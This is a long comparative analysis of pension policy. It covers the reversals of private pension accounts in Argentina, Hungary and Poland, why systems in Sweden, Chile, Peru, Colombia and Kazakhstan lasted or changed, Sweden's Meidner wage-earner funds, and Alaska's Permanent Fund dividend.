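| Savers | 9.5 million | 3.1 million | Nearly 17 million |
| Value of assets moved | About 7% of GDP | About 10% of GDP | About 9% of GDP |
| What moved | Every account | Accounts of the 97% who did not stay | 51.5% of every account |
| How a saver could keep the private account | Impossible | Register in person and lose future state pension rights | Keep the remainder automatically; file a form to go on contributing |
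| Use of the assets | Public reserve fund, which mostly lends to the state | Debt reduction and current spending | Mostly cancelled government bonds |

Ortiz and colleagues put the sums moved at 11 billion dollars in Hungary and 33 billion in Poland. Both figures look too low, because the forint and zloty totals were worth about 15 and 49 billion dollars at the exchange rates of the time.

### Why these countries took the savings

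All three governments were short of money, but so were many others. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania cut contributions to private accounts during deep recessions in 2009 but left existing savings alone. Naczyk and Domonkos, in *The Financial Crisis and Varieties of Pension Privatization Reversals in Eastern Europe*, compare Hungary, Poland and Slovakia to explain such differences. They argue that the financial crisis helped domestic opponents of the accounts everywhere, by revealing how much debt the reforms had caused and how much of the savings had gone into government bonds. How much these opponents could achieve depended on public debt and on what the funds held.

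A government with little debt can get enough money by redirecting new contributions to the state. One with debt near a legal or political limit also wants the assets already in the private funds, especially government bonds, because cancelling them lowers its debt at once without a sale. Hungary, with debt around 80 per cent of GDP, took nearly all the assets, and Poland, at about 55 per cent, took half. Slovakia owed less. In 2012 it cut the contribution to private funds from 9 to 4 per cent of wages but left the existing savings in place.

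The pension companies' power also depended on where they invested the funds. Chile's companies were hard to attack because banks and large firms relied on their money. Where the companies lent mainly to the government, few private borrowers had a reason to defend them, and the government could take over the funds and become the owner of its own debt.

Foreign ownership made the pension companies an easier target, since politicians could present a reversal as bringing national savings home. But it doesn't explain which countries went furthest, because foreign firms also owned much of the industry in Slovakia and Chile, where savers kept their accounts, and Swedish banks ran many of the Baltic funds.

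It is harder to judge whether savers had little loyalty to private pensions, because governments set the default. In Argentina in 2007, people who did nothing generally stayed with the private companies, and most people stayed. In Poland in 2014, people who did nothing had their contributions sent to ZUS, and 85 per cent ended up there. Most people in both countries ended up with the default, which is better evidence of inertia than of loyalty to either scheme. Hungary's 97 per cent is even weaker evidence about loyalty, since staying would have cost a saver most of a future pension.

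Opinion polls are a better guide in Argentina. Ortiz and colleagues cite a Latinobarómetro survey from late 2008 in which 89.5 per cent of people supported government control of pensions. Someone could support government control in general and still have wanted to keep their own account. But there were no protests like those that Chile's pension companies later faced, and the unions approved.

The strength of the executive seems to explain how quickly and completely each government acted. Orbán's two-thirds majority let him pass the law in weeks and weaken the court that might have stopped it. Fernández de Kirchner also had a comfortable majority on this issue, although the Senate had defeated her over export taxes three months earlier. Tusk's coalition, which had only a few seats to spare, took three years and left half of the savings in private hands. But Poland also had less debt than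 Hungary, and three cases are not enough to separate the effect of political strength from that of fiscal need.

### Who owned the account balances?

The law protected savers less than the word "ownership" suggests, because a pension account lacks some features of ordinary property. A worker must pay into it, cannot spend the money before retirement and usually cannot refuse the investment rules.

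Polish courts took this view most clearly. In 2008, before any reversal, the Supreme Court held that contributions to an OFE were public money collected for social insurance and did not become the worker's private property. The Constitutional Tribunal's 2015 ruling was consistent with that. On this reasoning, the reversal moved a public claim from one institution to another.

Argentina's 1993 law said that the savings belonged to the members. The 2008 law replaced the accounts with a public pension, and the courts did not order the return of the compulsory savings. In 2014, however, the Supreme Court ruled in favour of savers who wanted their voluntary contributions back. The distinction makes sense if a compulsory contribution is a kind of tax that buys a pension and a voluntary one is a person's own saving.

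In New York, investors who had refused to accept Argentina's debt restructuring persuaded a judge, Thomas Griesa, to freeze the pension companies' American investments. They argued that these investments now belonged to the Argentine state and could be used to pay its debts. An appeals court overturned the order in 2009 because Argentina had not used the investments for commercial activity in the United States, so its immunity as a state protected them.

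In Hungary the savers' claim to ownership was stronger, because they were also members of the associations that ran the funds. That may be why the government asked them for a decision that looked voluntary. Some national laws treat accounts as private property, so the state can move them only if members agree, according to the ILO's guidance on reversals in the book by Ortiz and colleagues. People who agree because they would otherwise lose three quarters of their pension give only weak consent.

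### Rescue or seizure?

The ILO sees the reversals as rescuing public pensions. Its strongest evidence is the size of the transition cost. Argentina's accounts were also producing little. In 2004 the private companies paid only 3.8 per cent of all pension benefits, and the state still had to top up many of their customers' pensions.

Some of the improvements that the ILO credits to Argentina's reversal had other causes. More than 90 per cent of older people now receive a pension, but this is mainly due to a programme that began in 2005, three years before the reversal, and let people claim a pension without a full contribution record. The ILO's chapter attributes most of the growth in contributions to higher wages and more formal jobs. It also reports that public debt fell from 53 to 38 per cent of GDP between 2009 and 2011, but this was after the transfer, so rapid growth and inflation must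 account for much of the fall.

Altiparmakov makes a more careful case that the reversals were a rescue. He argues that the original reforms in Eastern Europe were already harming long-term public finances, while most researchers attribute that harm to short-sighted reversals. If a country borrows to fund accounts that barely outperform the economy, ending them is sensible even if the minister responsible is thinking only of next year's deficit.

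The case for calling these takeovers seizures is that none of the three governments let savers make a free and informed choice. Argentina offered no choice, Hungary threatened savers, and Poland silenced one side while people were deciding. The governments also took an immediate benefit and left their successors to pay for it. Where they promised generous pensions in return, as Argentina did for older workers, those pensions may cost more in the long term than the accounts would have.

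The same governments could also let public pensions lose value. The basic pension that Argentina paid to every contributor fell from about 25 per cent of the average formal wage in 1994 to 13 per cent by the end of 2011. That year pensioners had more than 400,000 lawsuits pending against the social security administration, ANSES, many over failures to raise pensions with inflation.

Poland's reversal comes closest to a rescue, because savers received a recorded claim of equal value that grows with the economy, and could keep the rest of their investments. Hungary's looks most like a seizure, because the state used a penalty and spent part of the savings. In Argentina, the state kept the savings in a separate fund, so later governments have had to decide what to do with them.

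### What has become of Argentina's fund

ANSES holds the former private pension savings and its own past surpluses in a reserve called the Sustainability Guarantee Fund (FGS). The fund has to help keep pensions affordable and promote economic development, and governments of left and right have used it for both purposes.

Argentina's fund was worth 69.6 billion dollars in December 2025, or just over 10 per cent of GDP, about the same share as in 2013. According to El Cronista (2026), 76 per cent of it was in national government bonds. Most of the fund is therefore money the Argentine state owes itself. The remaining 24 per cent, about 17 billion dollars, is saved in other assets.

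The bonds make the fund a convenient lender. In 2023 the economy minister, Sergio Massa, announced that public bodies would hand their dollar bonds to the Treasury, when the FGS held about $13.7 billion of them. Officials told El Cronista that the transfer would increase the fund's value by about $2 billion. Whatever its effect on pensioners, Massa could arrange it without persuading any outside investor.

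Javier Milei, a libertarian who became president in December 2023, has celebrated the fund's growth. Its market value was 32.7 billion dollars in the month before he took office and more than doubled in two years, El Cronista reported. Much of the rise came from government bonds, which recovered as investors became less afraid of another default. But in 2024 the fund grew by 92 per cent in pesos while prices rose by 118 per cent, according to El Cronista, so it lost about 12 per cent of its value after inflation. Dollar comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because ANSES at one point switched from the official exchange rate to a market rate when converting the fund's value, Radio Reflejos reported.

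The government has also become a bigger shareholder. Between May and November 2025 the FGS bought shares worth 1.4 billion dollars, more than half of them in the oil company YPF. By March 2026 it owned 8 per cent of YPF, in which the state already had a majority, and 22.5 per cent of the bank Galicia. The fund has not published its portfolio since April 2025, so El Cronista (2026) reconstructed several of these holdings from company filings. ANSES tried and failed to get its candidates onto the governing bodies of BYMA, which runs the stock exchange, and the financial firm VALO at their annual meetings. Several companies were considering buying back their own shares to defend themselves.

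Investors worry about who will control these votes after the next election. *El Gobierno engorda la cartera accionaria del FGS* (Burgueño, 2026) reports growing support inside the government for instead selling the shares inherited from the pension companies to private owners. The sale price would matter a great deal to pensioners, and savers who lost their accounts in 2008 have no vote on it.

In August 2026 the economy minister, Luis Caputo, announced that the FGS would auction 2 trillion pesos of long-term funding to banks for mortgages (Primera Fuente, *Qué es el Fondo de Garantía de Sustentabilidad*, 2026). ATE, a state employees' union, said the loans would exclude working families and demanded an explanation in Congress (La Noticia 1, *ATE cuestionó el nuevo esquema de créditos hipotecarios con fondos de ANSES*, 2026). Perfil's *De “se la afanaron” a prestarla* (2026) pointed out that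 Milei had spent years criticising the state for using pension money. The plan may still be a reasonable investment if the banks repay with interest above inflation. It also gives private banks an income from the fund, as the pension companies had before 2008.

Banks are also gaining from a labour reform under which employers were due to start paying into a new Labour Assistance Fund (FAL) on 1 December 2026. The fund helps employers cover the cost of dismissals. Infobae's *Cuánto deja de recaudar el sistema previsional* (2026) reported that the change would reduce social security revenue. In *Los bancos se suben al FAL, las mini AFJP de Toto Caputo*, Rafele estimates that banks will manage more than 2 billion dollars a year and warns that the state will have to borrow to replace that money. The title compares the new accounts to the AFJPs, the old pension companies. The comparison is loose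 because the new accounts do not pay pensions, but the gap in public finances arises in the same way. Any wider pension reform will probably wait until after the 2027 election, according to Boasso's *La reforma previsional sigue esperando* (2026).

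## Why some private pension systems lasted

Most governments that opened private pension accounts had to find money for them, but only some later closed the accounts. Sweden, Chile and Mexico have kept theirs for more than a quarter of a century. Kazakhstan took its accounts away from private companies when it had plenty of oil money and little debt, so a shortage of cash is only part of the explanation. Another part is policy feedback, the way a law creates its own supporters or opponents.

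### How a law gains and loses defenders

In the 1990s the political scientist Paul Pierson used this idea to explain why Margaret Thatcher cut Britain's earnings-related state pension much further than Ronald Reagan cut American Social Security. The British scheme had started only in 1978, so few people had built up a large pension in it, and many employees had a workplace pension instead. Social Security had paid pensions since 1940, and its millions of pensioners had organisations to defend them. It was also harder to replace, because one generation would have had to pay for its parents' pensions while saving for its own.

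The transition cost therefore helps keep an old pay-as-you-go scheme in place. Once a country has switched, however, each year of borrowing to cover that cost gives the finance minister another reason to end the new accounts.

Pierson distinguished two ways a policy can change politics. It can give people money or organisation that they then want to keep, and it can change what they regard as theirs. *Policy Feedback*, by Béland, Campbell and Weaver, surveys later research on both. Pension companies are an example of the first, and Chileans' attachment to their own balances is one of the second.

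Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows several American reforms after Congress passed them. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later abolished the agency that had set their fares and routes. The airlines rebuilt their networks around large hubs, so even those that had opposed the law would have lost money from a return to regulation. The 1986 tax reform removed many special deductions in return for lower rates, but Congress soon began adding new ones. No industry had built its business around a simple tax code. Patashnik concludes that a reform is safest when it removes the institutions that could restore the old rules and leads firms to make investments that depend on the new ones.

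Chile's pension reform fits this explanation well. The government closed the public scheme to new workers, and banks and large firms came to depend on the pension companies' money. Argentina kept a working public scheme beside the private one, which made it possible to move 9.5 million people into the public scheme within weeks. Bolivia doesn't fit, because it closed its public scheme in the 1990s and still passed a law in 2010 to take over the private accounts.

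Patashnik has since paid more attention to failure. Patashnik, in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, points out that a policy may build support among voters and organised groups but may also provoke a reaction against itself. Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argue that such negative feedback is very common, and that positive feedback does not always produce stability. In later work they describe three ways in which a policy can undermine itself, and pension reform has examples of each:

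- An organised group suffers losses that it did not expect. Chilean teachers and other public employees who had moved into accounts in the 1980s later found that their pensions were smaller than those of colleagues who had stayed in the old scheme, and many of them marched against the AFPs.
- Politicians make use of voters' fear of losing something. Hungary's government did this when it told savers that they would give up future state pension rights by staying in a private fund.
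- Alternatives appear that nobody was considering when the law passed. Peru let people withdraw pension savings a few months before Chile did, so Chilean legislators had a working example.

### What it means for a system to last

People may call a pension system stable because the law still requires workers to pay into individual accounts, because the money has stayed in the system, or because the system has done what its designers promised. A system can meet one of these criteria but not another.

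Chile's law has survived since 1981, but savers took out about a quarter of the money in a single year, and low pensions were a main reason for the protests against the pension companies. Australia also let people withdraw savings during the pandemic, up to 20,000 Australian dollars each, but they took out nearly 38 billion, only a little over 1 per cent of the pool. Mexico's law has survived and its pension companies are larger than ever, but in 2024 the government moved the unclaimed savings of people aged 70 and over into a state fund, where they or their heirs can still claim them.

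It is hardest to judge whether a system kept its promises, because the promises varied so much. The World Bank promised growth and wider coverage, while Chile's labour minister promised workers a stake in the economy. It is much easier to check whether the law stayed in force, which may be why most counts of successes and reversals rely on that.

### Sweden: five parties and a state fund

Sweden's reform started with a 1994 agreement between the Social Democrats and four parties to their right, and parliament passed the main laws in 1998. A contribution of 18.5 per cent of pensionable pay funds the system. Of this, 16 points go to notional accounts and 2.5 points go to the premium pension, an individual account that the saver invests in funds. The small share was a compromise between the parties on the right, which had wanted more invested saving, and the many Social Democrats who had wanted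 none.

The parties also agreed to change the system only together, through a standing committee called the Pension Group. Each gave up the chance to rewrite pensions after winning an election, in return for protection against the others doing so. The agreement came under strain after the financial crisis, when a rule meant to keep the notional accounts solvent cut pensions in 2010 and 2011 and angered pensioners. The parties jointly softened the rule but kept the system's structure.

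Sweden's system was also easier to afford than most. The country diverted only 2.5 points and had a public reserve fund worth several years of pension payments. When the EU stopped counting premium pension contributions as public revenue, Sweden's reported budget balance fell by about 1 per cent of GDP, but the budget was in surplus. The same rule had pushed Hungary and Poland towards their limits.

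A state agency collects the contributions and keeps all the accounts. It pools savers' orders, so a fund manager deals with one large customer and does not know who the savers are. Managers must also refund part of their usual fee. When the system opened in 2000, savers could choose among more than 450 funds, and the state and the fund companies both advertised heavily to persuade them to choose. About two thirds did, and everyone else's money went into the default fund, run by a state body called AP7.

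In a 2004 study of that first round, the economists Henrik Cronqvist and Richard Thaler found that people who chose for themselves paid an average fee of 0.77 per cent of assets a year, while the default fund charged 0.17 per cent. At a return of 5 per cent over forty years, the higher fee would reduce the final balance by about 17 per cent and the lower one by about 4 per cent. The most popular private choice was a technology fund that had gained more than 500 per cent over the previous five years and lost about 70 per cent over the next three.

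Within a few years, fewer than one in ten new savers were choosing a fund. AP7 now has most of the savers and roughly half of the money, and it charges less than 0.1 per cent a year. Like Norway's oil fund, it is a state investor that buys company shares around the world. It has earned more than the average private fund in the system, partly because it borrows to buy extra shares. This borrowing would deepen its losses if share prices fell for a long time.

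Despite central record-keeping, firms still telephoned savers, offered to manage their choices for a fee and steered them into particular funds. The worst cases involved the fund companies Falcon Funds, based in Malta, and Allra, which had more than 100,000 premium pension savers. Prosecutors said managers had used savers' money to buy overpriced securities and had enriched themselves through the deals. Swedish courts convicted people in both cases, although in Allra's case only after a lower court had acquitted them.

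The Pension Group responded by shrinking the market. From 2018, a fund company needed a track record and substantial money from customers outside the pension system, and sellers could no longer sign savers up by telephone. Hundreds of funds left. In 2022, parliament created a new agency to select funds by public tender, one category at a time. Managers must now compete for the agency's approval on cost and quality, and the agency can replace a fund on behalf of savers who never look at their accounts.

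Fund companies criticised the tender plan but had limited means of resisting it. The premium pension was only one part of their business, and its low fees gave them less to lose than Chile's companies had. The political parties had also already agreed among themselves. Nobody can withdraw the savings before retirement age, so they have stayed in the system, and they have grown considerably faster than the notional accounts. The scandals suggest that the fault lay in the open market for funds, which the parties were able to replace without touching anybody's account.

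### Kazakhstan: accounts without private managers

In 1998 Kazakhstan went further than Sweden. It stopped granting new rights in its Soviet-era pension scheme and required workers to put 10 per cent of their pay into individual accounts. By early 2013 ten private companies, many tied to domestic banks, were competing with one state-owned fund. That January President Nursultan Nazarbayev, who had governed since independence, announced that the state would merge them all.

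A law followed in June, and by the spring of 2014 a single state-run fund held every account, with the central bank investing the money. Savers kept their balances, which their families can inherit, and the state still guaranteed that they would get back at least their contributions adjusted for inflation. The law halved the maximum fees, from 15 to 7.5 per cent of investment income and from 0.05 to 0.025 per cent of assets a month.

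Officials said the private companies had cost too much and earned too little. They had a case, because returns had often fallen behind inflation and the state's guarantee left taxpayers to make up the difference. But the merger also gave the government control of savings worth about a tenth of GDP, which it could lend to banks and state companies.

Ortiz and colleagues count Kazakhstan's 2013 merger of its private pension funds into a state-run fund as a reversal, although the state did not replace savings with a promise of a public pension, as governments did in Argentina, Hungary and Poland. The government did not need the money to repair its accounts, because public debt was below 15 per cent of GDP and it had a large oil fund. The private managers had rich domestic owners, but the president faced no serious electoral rivals and did not need the owners' support. Pinochet had no rivals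 either, but he was short of foreign credit, which Chile's business groups could supply.

Savers now depended on how well the state managed the money. The fund had lent $250 million to the International Bank of Azerbaijan, which stopped paying its creditors in 2017. That year the police arrested the fund's former head over its purchase of a small company's bonds. Since 2021 people with savings above a set threshold have been able to withdraw the excess for housing or medical treatment, and they took out more than 2 trillion tenge in the first year. They can also move part of their savings to a private manager, but very few have.

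### Peru: a law that survived and savings that did not

Since 1993, Peruvian workers have chosen between a state pay-as-you-go scheme and an account with a private company. By the end of 2019 the companies managed about 175 billion soles, nearly a quarter of GDP. Savers had been able to withdraw almost everything at retirement since 2016, so the accounts were already more like ordinary savings than a pension.

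In the spring of 2020, with much of the economy closed, Peru's government let people withdraw small sums from their pension accounts, and Congress then allowed much larger withdrawals. Congress kept authorising them after the pandemic passed, usually against the advice of the finance ministry and the central bank. Savers withdrew about 115 billion soles (some 30 billion dollars) in seven rounds between 2020 and 2024. More than two million accounts were empty by 2022.

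Parliament then tried to repair the system with a law passed in September 2024. The law enrols people automatically at 18 and sends those who make no choice to the public scheme. It sets a minimum pension of 600 soles a month for people with twenty years of contributions, lets banks compete with the pension companies, and adds a small percentage of what savers spend in shops to their pensions. It would also have made self-employed people contribute and stopped those under 40 from withdrawing nearly all their savings at retirement.

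Congress dropped those last two measures within a year, in September 2025, as young people protested in Lima against the pension rules and the government. It also authorised an eighth withdrawal of up to 21,400 soles a person (about 6,000 dollars). Officials expected these withdrawals to total about 27 billion soles.

Peru's Congress let workers withdraw their private pension savings, but did not seize the savings for the state or repeal the pension law. Legislators could give people their own money immediately without spending from that year's budget, while the resulting smaller pensions would come decades later. Members of the public scheme also wanted money back. In December 2020 Congress passed a law to return some of their contributions, but the Constitutional Tribunal struck it down, and the contributions had already gone to pay other people's pensions. Holding real assets in workers'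 names may protect them from being taken by a government, but it also makes it easier for a legislature to let workers withdraw them early.

### Colombia: a public scheme for the first part of every wage

Colombia's system, which dates from the same period, also made the public scheme and private companies compete for each worker. In July 2024, left-wing President Gustavo Petro signed a law that would have them share each worker instead. *El abecé de la reforma pensional que la Corte Constitucional avaló* (Barros, 2026) describes this as a move from competition to complementarity.

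Under the law, everyone contributes to the public scheme, Colpensiones, on earnings up to 2.3 times the minimum wage, and to an individual account with a private company on anything above that. Someone earning twice the minimum wage would send no new contributions to a company. Someone earning four times the minimum would send 42.5 per cent of each contribution, or 25 per cent under Petro's original bill, which set the line at three minimum wages. Most contributors earn less than 2.3 times the minimum wage, so the companies would lose the new contributions of most of their customers.

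The law was supposed to take effect in July 2025, but in June the Constitutional Court suspended it after finding that the House of Representatives had not debated the bill properly. The House voted again. On 25 August 2026 the Court upheld most of the law by seven votes to one and set a new starting date of 1 April 2027, as Barros reports. It returned nine items that the House had still not handled correctly. They included the management of a new public savings fund and the rules for mothers' pensions, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Corte Constitucional dejó en firme la reforma pensional* (2026).

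*Plenaria de la Cámara de Representantes subsanó los vicios* (Ibañez Pita, 2026) reported that the House finished on 28 October and sent the law back to the Court. Members had rejected or withdrawn every pending amendment so that their text would match the Senate's and need no reconciliation, according to *Reforma pensional sigue en pie, pero aún atrapada entre tribunales* (Semana, 2026). At the end of October the Court still had to decide whether this was enough, and the new system was not yet operating.

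The Court has not settled whether the substance of the law is constitutional. The Corte Constitucional's *Flash digital de la Sala Plena 31* (2026) limits the August ruling to the procedural faults that the judges examined. El Universal's *Reforma pensional* (2026) reports that other lawsuits challenge the substance, including the law's effect on property and freedom of choice.

After Petro left office, senators from the right-wing Centro Democrático party introduced a bill in late October 2026 to replace his pension reform. It would let workers choose again between Colpensiones and a private company for earnings up to 2.3 minimum wages (Radio Santa Fe, *Centro Democrático radicó contrarreforma pensional; estos los puntos claves*, 2026). People earning more would have six months to choose a private company for earnings above that level, and the system would randomly assign a company to those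 who did not choose. Random assignment gives a company new customers regardless of its fee, whereas Chile's auctions send them to the lowest bidder. But the bill would also cap the yearly fee at 0.6 per cent of assets.

Sponsors of the bill to replace Petro's law say that the law adds 470 trillion pesos to the deficit and will exhaust the new savings fund by 2070. In its first years the law should help the treasury, as redirected contributions did in Argentina. That is tempting for a government with a deficit close to 7 per cent of GDP in 2024, although part of the money is meant for the savings fund. Semana reports that the replacement bill would abolish that fund.

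Petro's reform in Colombia would let pension companies keep the accounts they already manage until those savers retire, so they could collect asset fees on old balances for years. The reform would take less from savers than Argentina did in 2008, and would leave the companies with a smaller business to defend.

### Comparing the cases

| Country | Pressure on public finances | Where money goes by default | Fees | Who manages the money | Agreement behind the law | Outcome |
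|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Low | State fund | Low | State and private funds | Five parties | Law and savings both lasted |
| Australia | Low | Fund in the worker's award, now the worker's existing fund | Middling | Union–employer and private funds | Labor and unions; later governments kept it | Lasted and grew |
| Chile | Low until the 2010s | Lowest bidder, for new workers | High, then lower | Private, largely foreign | None in 1980; cross-party in 2025 | Law lasted; a quarter of savings withdrawn |
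| Mexico | Moderate | Company assigned by the regulator | High, then capped | Mostly private | Narrow at first; broad in 2020 | Lasted |
| Peru | Low | Public scheme, under the 2024 law | High | Private | Weak | Law lasted; most savings withdrawn |
| Colombia | High | Public scheme, under the 2024 law | Middling | Private, largely domestic | Narrow | New law still in court |
| Kazakhstan | Low | State-run fund | Cut by half in 2013 | Domestic banks, then the state | President's decision | Accounts kept; private managers removed |
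| Argentina | High | Public scheme, from 2007 | High | Mostly banks | Bargained in 1993 | Ended |
| Hungary | High | Public scheme, in 2011 | Middling | Mostly banks and insurers | Narrow | Nearly ended |
| Poland | High | Public scheme, in 2014 | Middling | Mostly foreign | Broad in the 1990s | Half the savings moved |

The clearest pattern is that Argentina, Hungary and Poland were all under heavy fiscal pressure when they replaced private savings with promises of state pensions, and none of the countries under low pressure did this. But fiscal pressure does not predict whether savers will empty their own accounts. Peru and Chile had modest public debt when they allowed withdrawals in 2020, and Estonia had the lowest in the EU when it did so in 2021.

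Default rules are a good guide to where most people's money ends up, but they don't explain well why a system lasts. A government that wants to end private accounts can change the default first, as Argentina and Poland did. Sweden's default probably helped its system survive by giving people who ignored their pensions a low-fee fund that performed well, leaving politicians fewer disappointed savers to appeal to.

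Fee levels do not explain which systems lasted. Chile's private system lasted and Argentina's ended, though both charged high fees, and Sweden's lasted with low ones. High fees fund lobbying, but they also give critics something to attack. Ownership of the pension companies does not explain it either, since Chile's largely foreign-owned companies kept their business while the well-connected domestic owners in Kazakhstan lost theirs.

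Broad agreement may have helped Sweden's system last, but it was not enough in Poland. Poland's reform of the late 1990s also had support from left and right, and a centre-right government still took half of the savings. The Swedish parties had a standing committee in which each could object to a change, and Poland had nothing similar. Sweden also had sound public finances, so its record doesn't show whether the committee would have protected the system under Poland's debt limit. Chile's law was adopted without democratic agreement and has lasted 45 years.

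Ten countries are too few to separate these influences. Even if each of the five characteristics had only two possible values, they could combine in 32 ways, and ten countries can cover at most ten of them. The ten are not a random sample either. Sweden and Australia were richer than the thirty countries that the ILO counts and designed their systems largely on their own. Of the other eight, Chile came first, and the rest learned from it or from one another. Hungary and Poland also had to meet the same EU deficit rules during the same financial crisis.

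## Public and worker funds that own company shares

Pension funds buy company shares with money that workers have paid in. In June 1976 the congress of LO, Sweden's largest union confederation, voted for a plan requiring large companies to issue new shares every year and give them to union-run funds. Within a few decades, the unions would have controlled much of Swedish industry. Parliament eventually passed a much weaker version, which lasted less than ten years. Alaska and Norway have public funds that own shares in thousands of companies, and these have lasted much longer.

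### The Meidner plan

Rudolf Meidner, an LO economist, designed the Swedish funds with Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond. LO bargained for similar pay for similar work at every company, whatever the employer could afford. This raised low wages, but it also let the most successful companies pay less than they could have. Meidner (1978), in *Employee Investment Funds*, pointed out that when workers at such a company held down their wage demands, the money did not reach low-paid workers elsewhere but stayed in the company as extra profit, which made the shareholders richer.

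Meidner wanted workers to own some of that profit collectively while the money stayed in the company to fund investment. Under his plan, every company with more than 50 or 100 employees (he left the exact threshold open) would issue new voting shares to workers as a group each year, worth 20 per cent of its profit before tax.

Take a company whose owners' capital is worth 1,000 and which makes a profit of 100. It issues shares worth 20 to the funds. If it pays out half of the profit in tax and dividends and keeps the rest, its capital grows to 1,050, and the funds own 20 of that, or about 1.9 per cent. The next year they receive another 1.9 per cent of the company, while the new issue slightly dilutes everybody's earlier shares. After n years the funds own a fraction

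1 − (1 − 0.019)^n

of the company, which comes to about 17 per cent after ten years and 49 per cent after thirty-five. The old owners would still get richer. Their capital would grow from 1,000 to about 2,800 over the thirty-five years, but without the plan it would have reached 5,500, and they would have kept all the votes.

The formula closely matches LO's projections, which Ikebe (2022) reproduces in *Contradictions of Social Democracy*, a history of the funds based on union and party archives. The table gives the funds' share of a company at different profit rates.

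| Years after the start | 5% profit | 10% profit | 15% profit | 20% profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 24% | 30% |
| 20 | 18% | 32% | 43% | 52% |
| 35 | 29% | 49% | 62% | 72% |
| 50 | 38% | 62% | 75% | 84% |

Owners of more profitable companies would have lost control sooner. OnLabor, an American labour law blog, reports a projection that Volvo's employees would have had working control in five years and a majority stake within twenty.

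Workers could not have sold any part of the funds, because sales would have returned the votes to private owners. They also would not have received the dividends, which were meant for things like workers' education and research. In a survey of 18,000 LO members, 95 per cent preferred collective use of the dividends to individual payments. Local unions would have cast the first 20 per cent of the votes in each company. Votes beyond that would have gone to funds for each industry, with boards that unions mostly chose.

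### The weaker law of 1983

LO's political ally, the Social Democratic Party, lost the September 1976 election after 44 years in government. Its leaders had never liked Meidner's plan. In February 1978 a joint committee weakened the plan by limiting it to companies with more than 500 employees and letting parliament reset the rate every five years, but the party's board still rejected it. In 1981 LO and the party adopted a version by Kjell-Olof Feldt, the party's leading economist, under which the funds would receive cash and buy shares on the market.

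The Social Democrats returned to power in 1982, and parliament passed the law in December 1983 by 164 votes to 158. During the final debate, a newspaper photographer caught Feldt, by then finance minister, writing a rhyme that called the funds "shit". Westerberg (2022), in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*, sets out the law's terms. Employers paid an extra pension contribution of 0.2 per cent and a 20 per cent tax on profits above 500,000 kronor. Five regional funds each received 400 million kronor a year, and the payments would stop in 1990. No fund could hold more than 8 per cent of the votes in a listed company.

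The Swedish Employers' Confederation (SAF) had been campaigning against the funds since 1978. By one estimate that Ikebe cites, it spent about 60 million kronor in 1982, more than all the parties together spent on that year's election. Between September 1981 and August 1982, opposition to the funds among Swedes rose from 38 to 57 per cent, and support fell from 27 to 15 per cent. On 4 October 1983, at least 75,000 people, many of them small business owners, marched against the funds in Stockholm.

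The employers also worked inside the unions. SIF, a large white-collar union, surveyed members in 1978 and found 53 per cent in favour of some kind of fund and 40 per cent opposed. SAF helped opponents organise in local branches, and the following year the white-collar confederation declined to take a position. Blue-collar workers objected that they would get no money individually, and in 1981 Leif Blomberg, the new leader of the metalworkers' union, demanded that the funds pay each member directly. Feldt's version, like Meidner's, paid individuals nothing, and it no longer offered them control of their companies.

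Historians have usually credited the business campaign with defeating Meidner's plan. Ikebe argues that the party's leaders had already defeated it, because most of the campaign came after they had removed the compulsory transfer of shares. LO's members supported the original plan but did not organise independently to save it. The dates support Ikebe's argument, but business may still have had influence before 1981. Feldt's caution is an example of structural power, since he believed that the funds could work only if industry cooperated. Warner, in *What is it actually about?*, also stresses the order of events and describes the mobilisation as asymmetric, with employers on the streets and labour largely absent.

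### How the funds ended

By the end of 1991 the five funds were worth 20.1 billion kronor and owned 2.6 per cent of the Stockholm stock exchange. If they had pooled their votes, they could in theory have controlled some large companies, but they never did. Union members held seven of the nine seats on each board, and the funds behaved much like other investment companies.

The financial record of the Swedish wage-earner funds depends on the year in which the figures end. Using figures up to 1989, Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992) found in *Swedish wage-earner funds* that the funds generally met their financial goals but gave workers little influence. Westerberg's figures include the fall in share prices in 1990 and 1991. One state agency calculated that the funds had done 1.5 per cent worse than a stock index, and another put the gap at 5 per cent. Neither result was bad enough to justify abolition,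 and Westerberg finds that the centre-right government that took office in 1991 abolished the funds for ideological reasons. Hardly anybody had asked for payments into the funds to continue beyond 1990.

The new government sold the shares and dispersed the money so that the Social Democrats could not bring the funds back. Share prices rose during the sale, and the government ended up with about 27 billion kronor to give away. Around 20 billion went to research foundations and universities. Most of the rest went to two state-created venture capital companies, and businesses that had paid the profits tax received shares in the new ventures. One of the two, Bure, became a leading investor in private hospitals and schools, so a plan to give workers control of industry helped pay for the privatisation of public services.

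### Alaska's oil fund and its dividend

Alaska leased the Prudhoe Bay oil field in 1969 for $900 million and spent the money within a few years. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The legislature may spend the fund's earnings by a simple majority vote, but it can never spend the principal.

Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed it, expected people to defend a fund that paid them. The formula in state law takes 21 per cent of the fund's total realised earnings over five years and gives half of that to residents. If the fund earned 5 billion dollars a year, the five-year total would be 25 billion, and about 2.6 billion would go to dividends, or nearly 4,400 dollars each for 600,000 people.

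Alaska has no income tax and no state-wide sales tax, so oil paid for most of the government. The price of oil collapsed in 2014. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which fell to 1,022 dollars from 2,072 the year before. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the veto was legal, because a dividend needs a yearly budget vote regardless of the formula. A 2018 law then let the legislature draw about 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year to pay for both dividends and public services. The law did not specify how to split the money, and legislators have argued about it ever since.

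In April 2026 an Alaska House committee added a dividend of roughly 3,800 dollars to the budget, close to what the old formula implies, while Senate leaders held to 1,000 dollars (KMXT, *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices*, 2026). Days later, the full House settled on 1,500 dollars by 21 votes to 19 (KTOO, *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend*, 2026). The final amount was 1,200 dollars, including 200 dollars of energy relief paid from unexpected oil revenue, not from the fund (Miami Herald, *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*).

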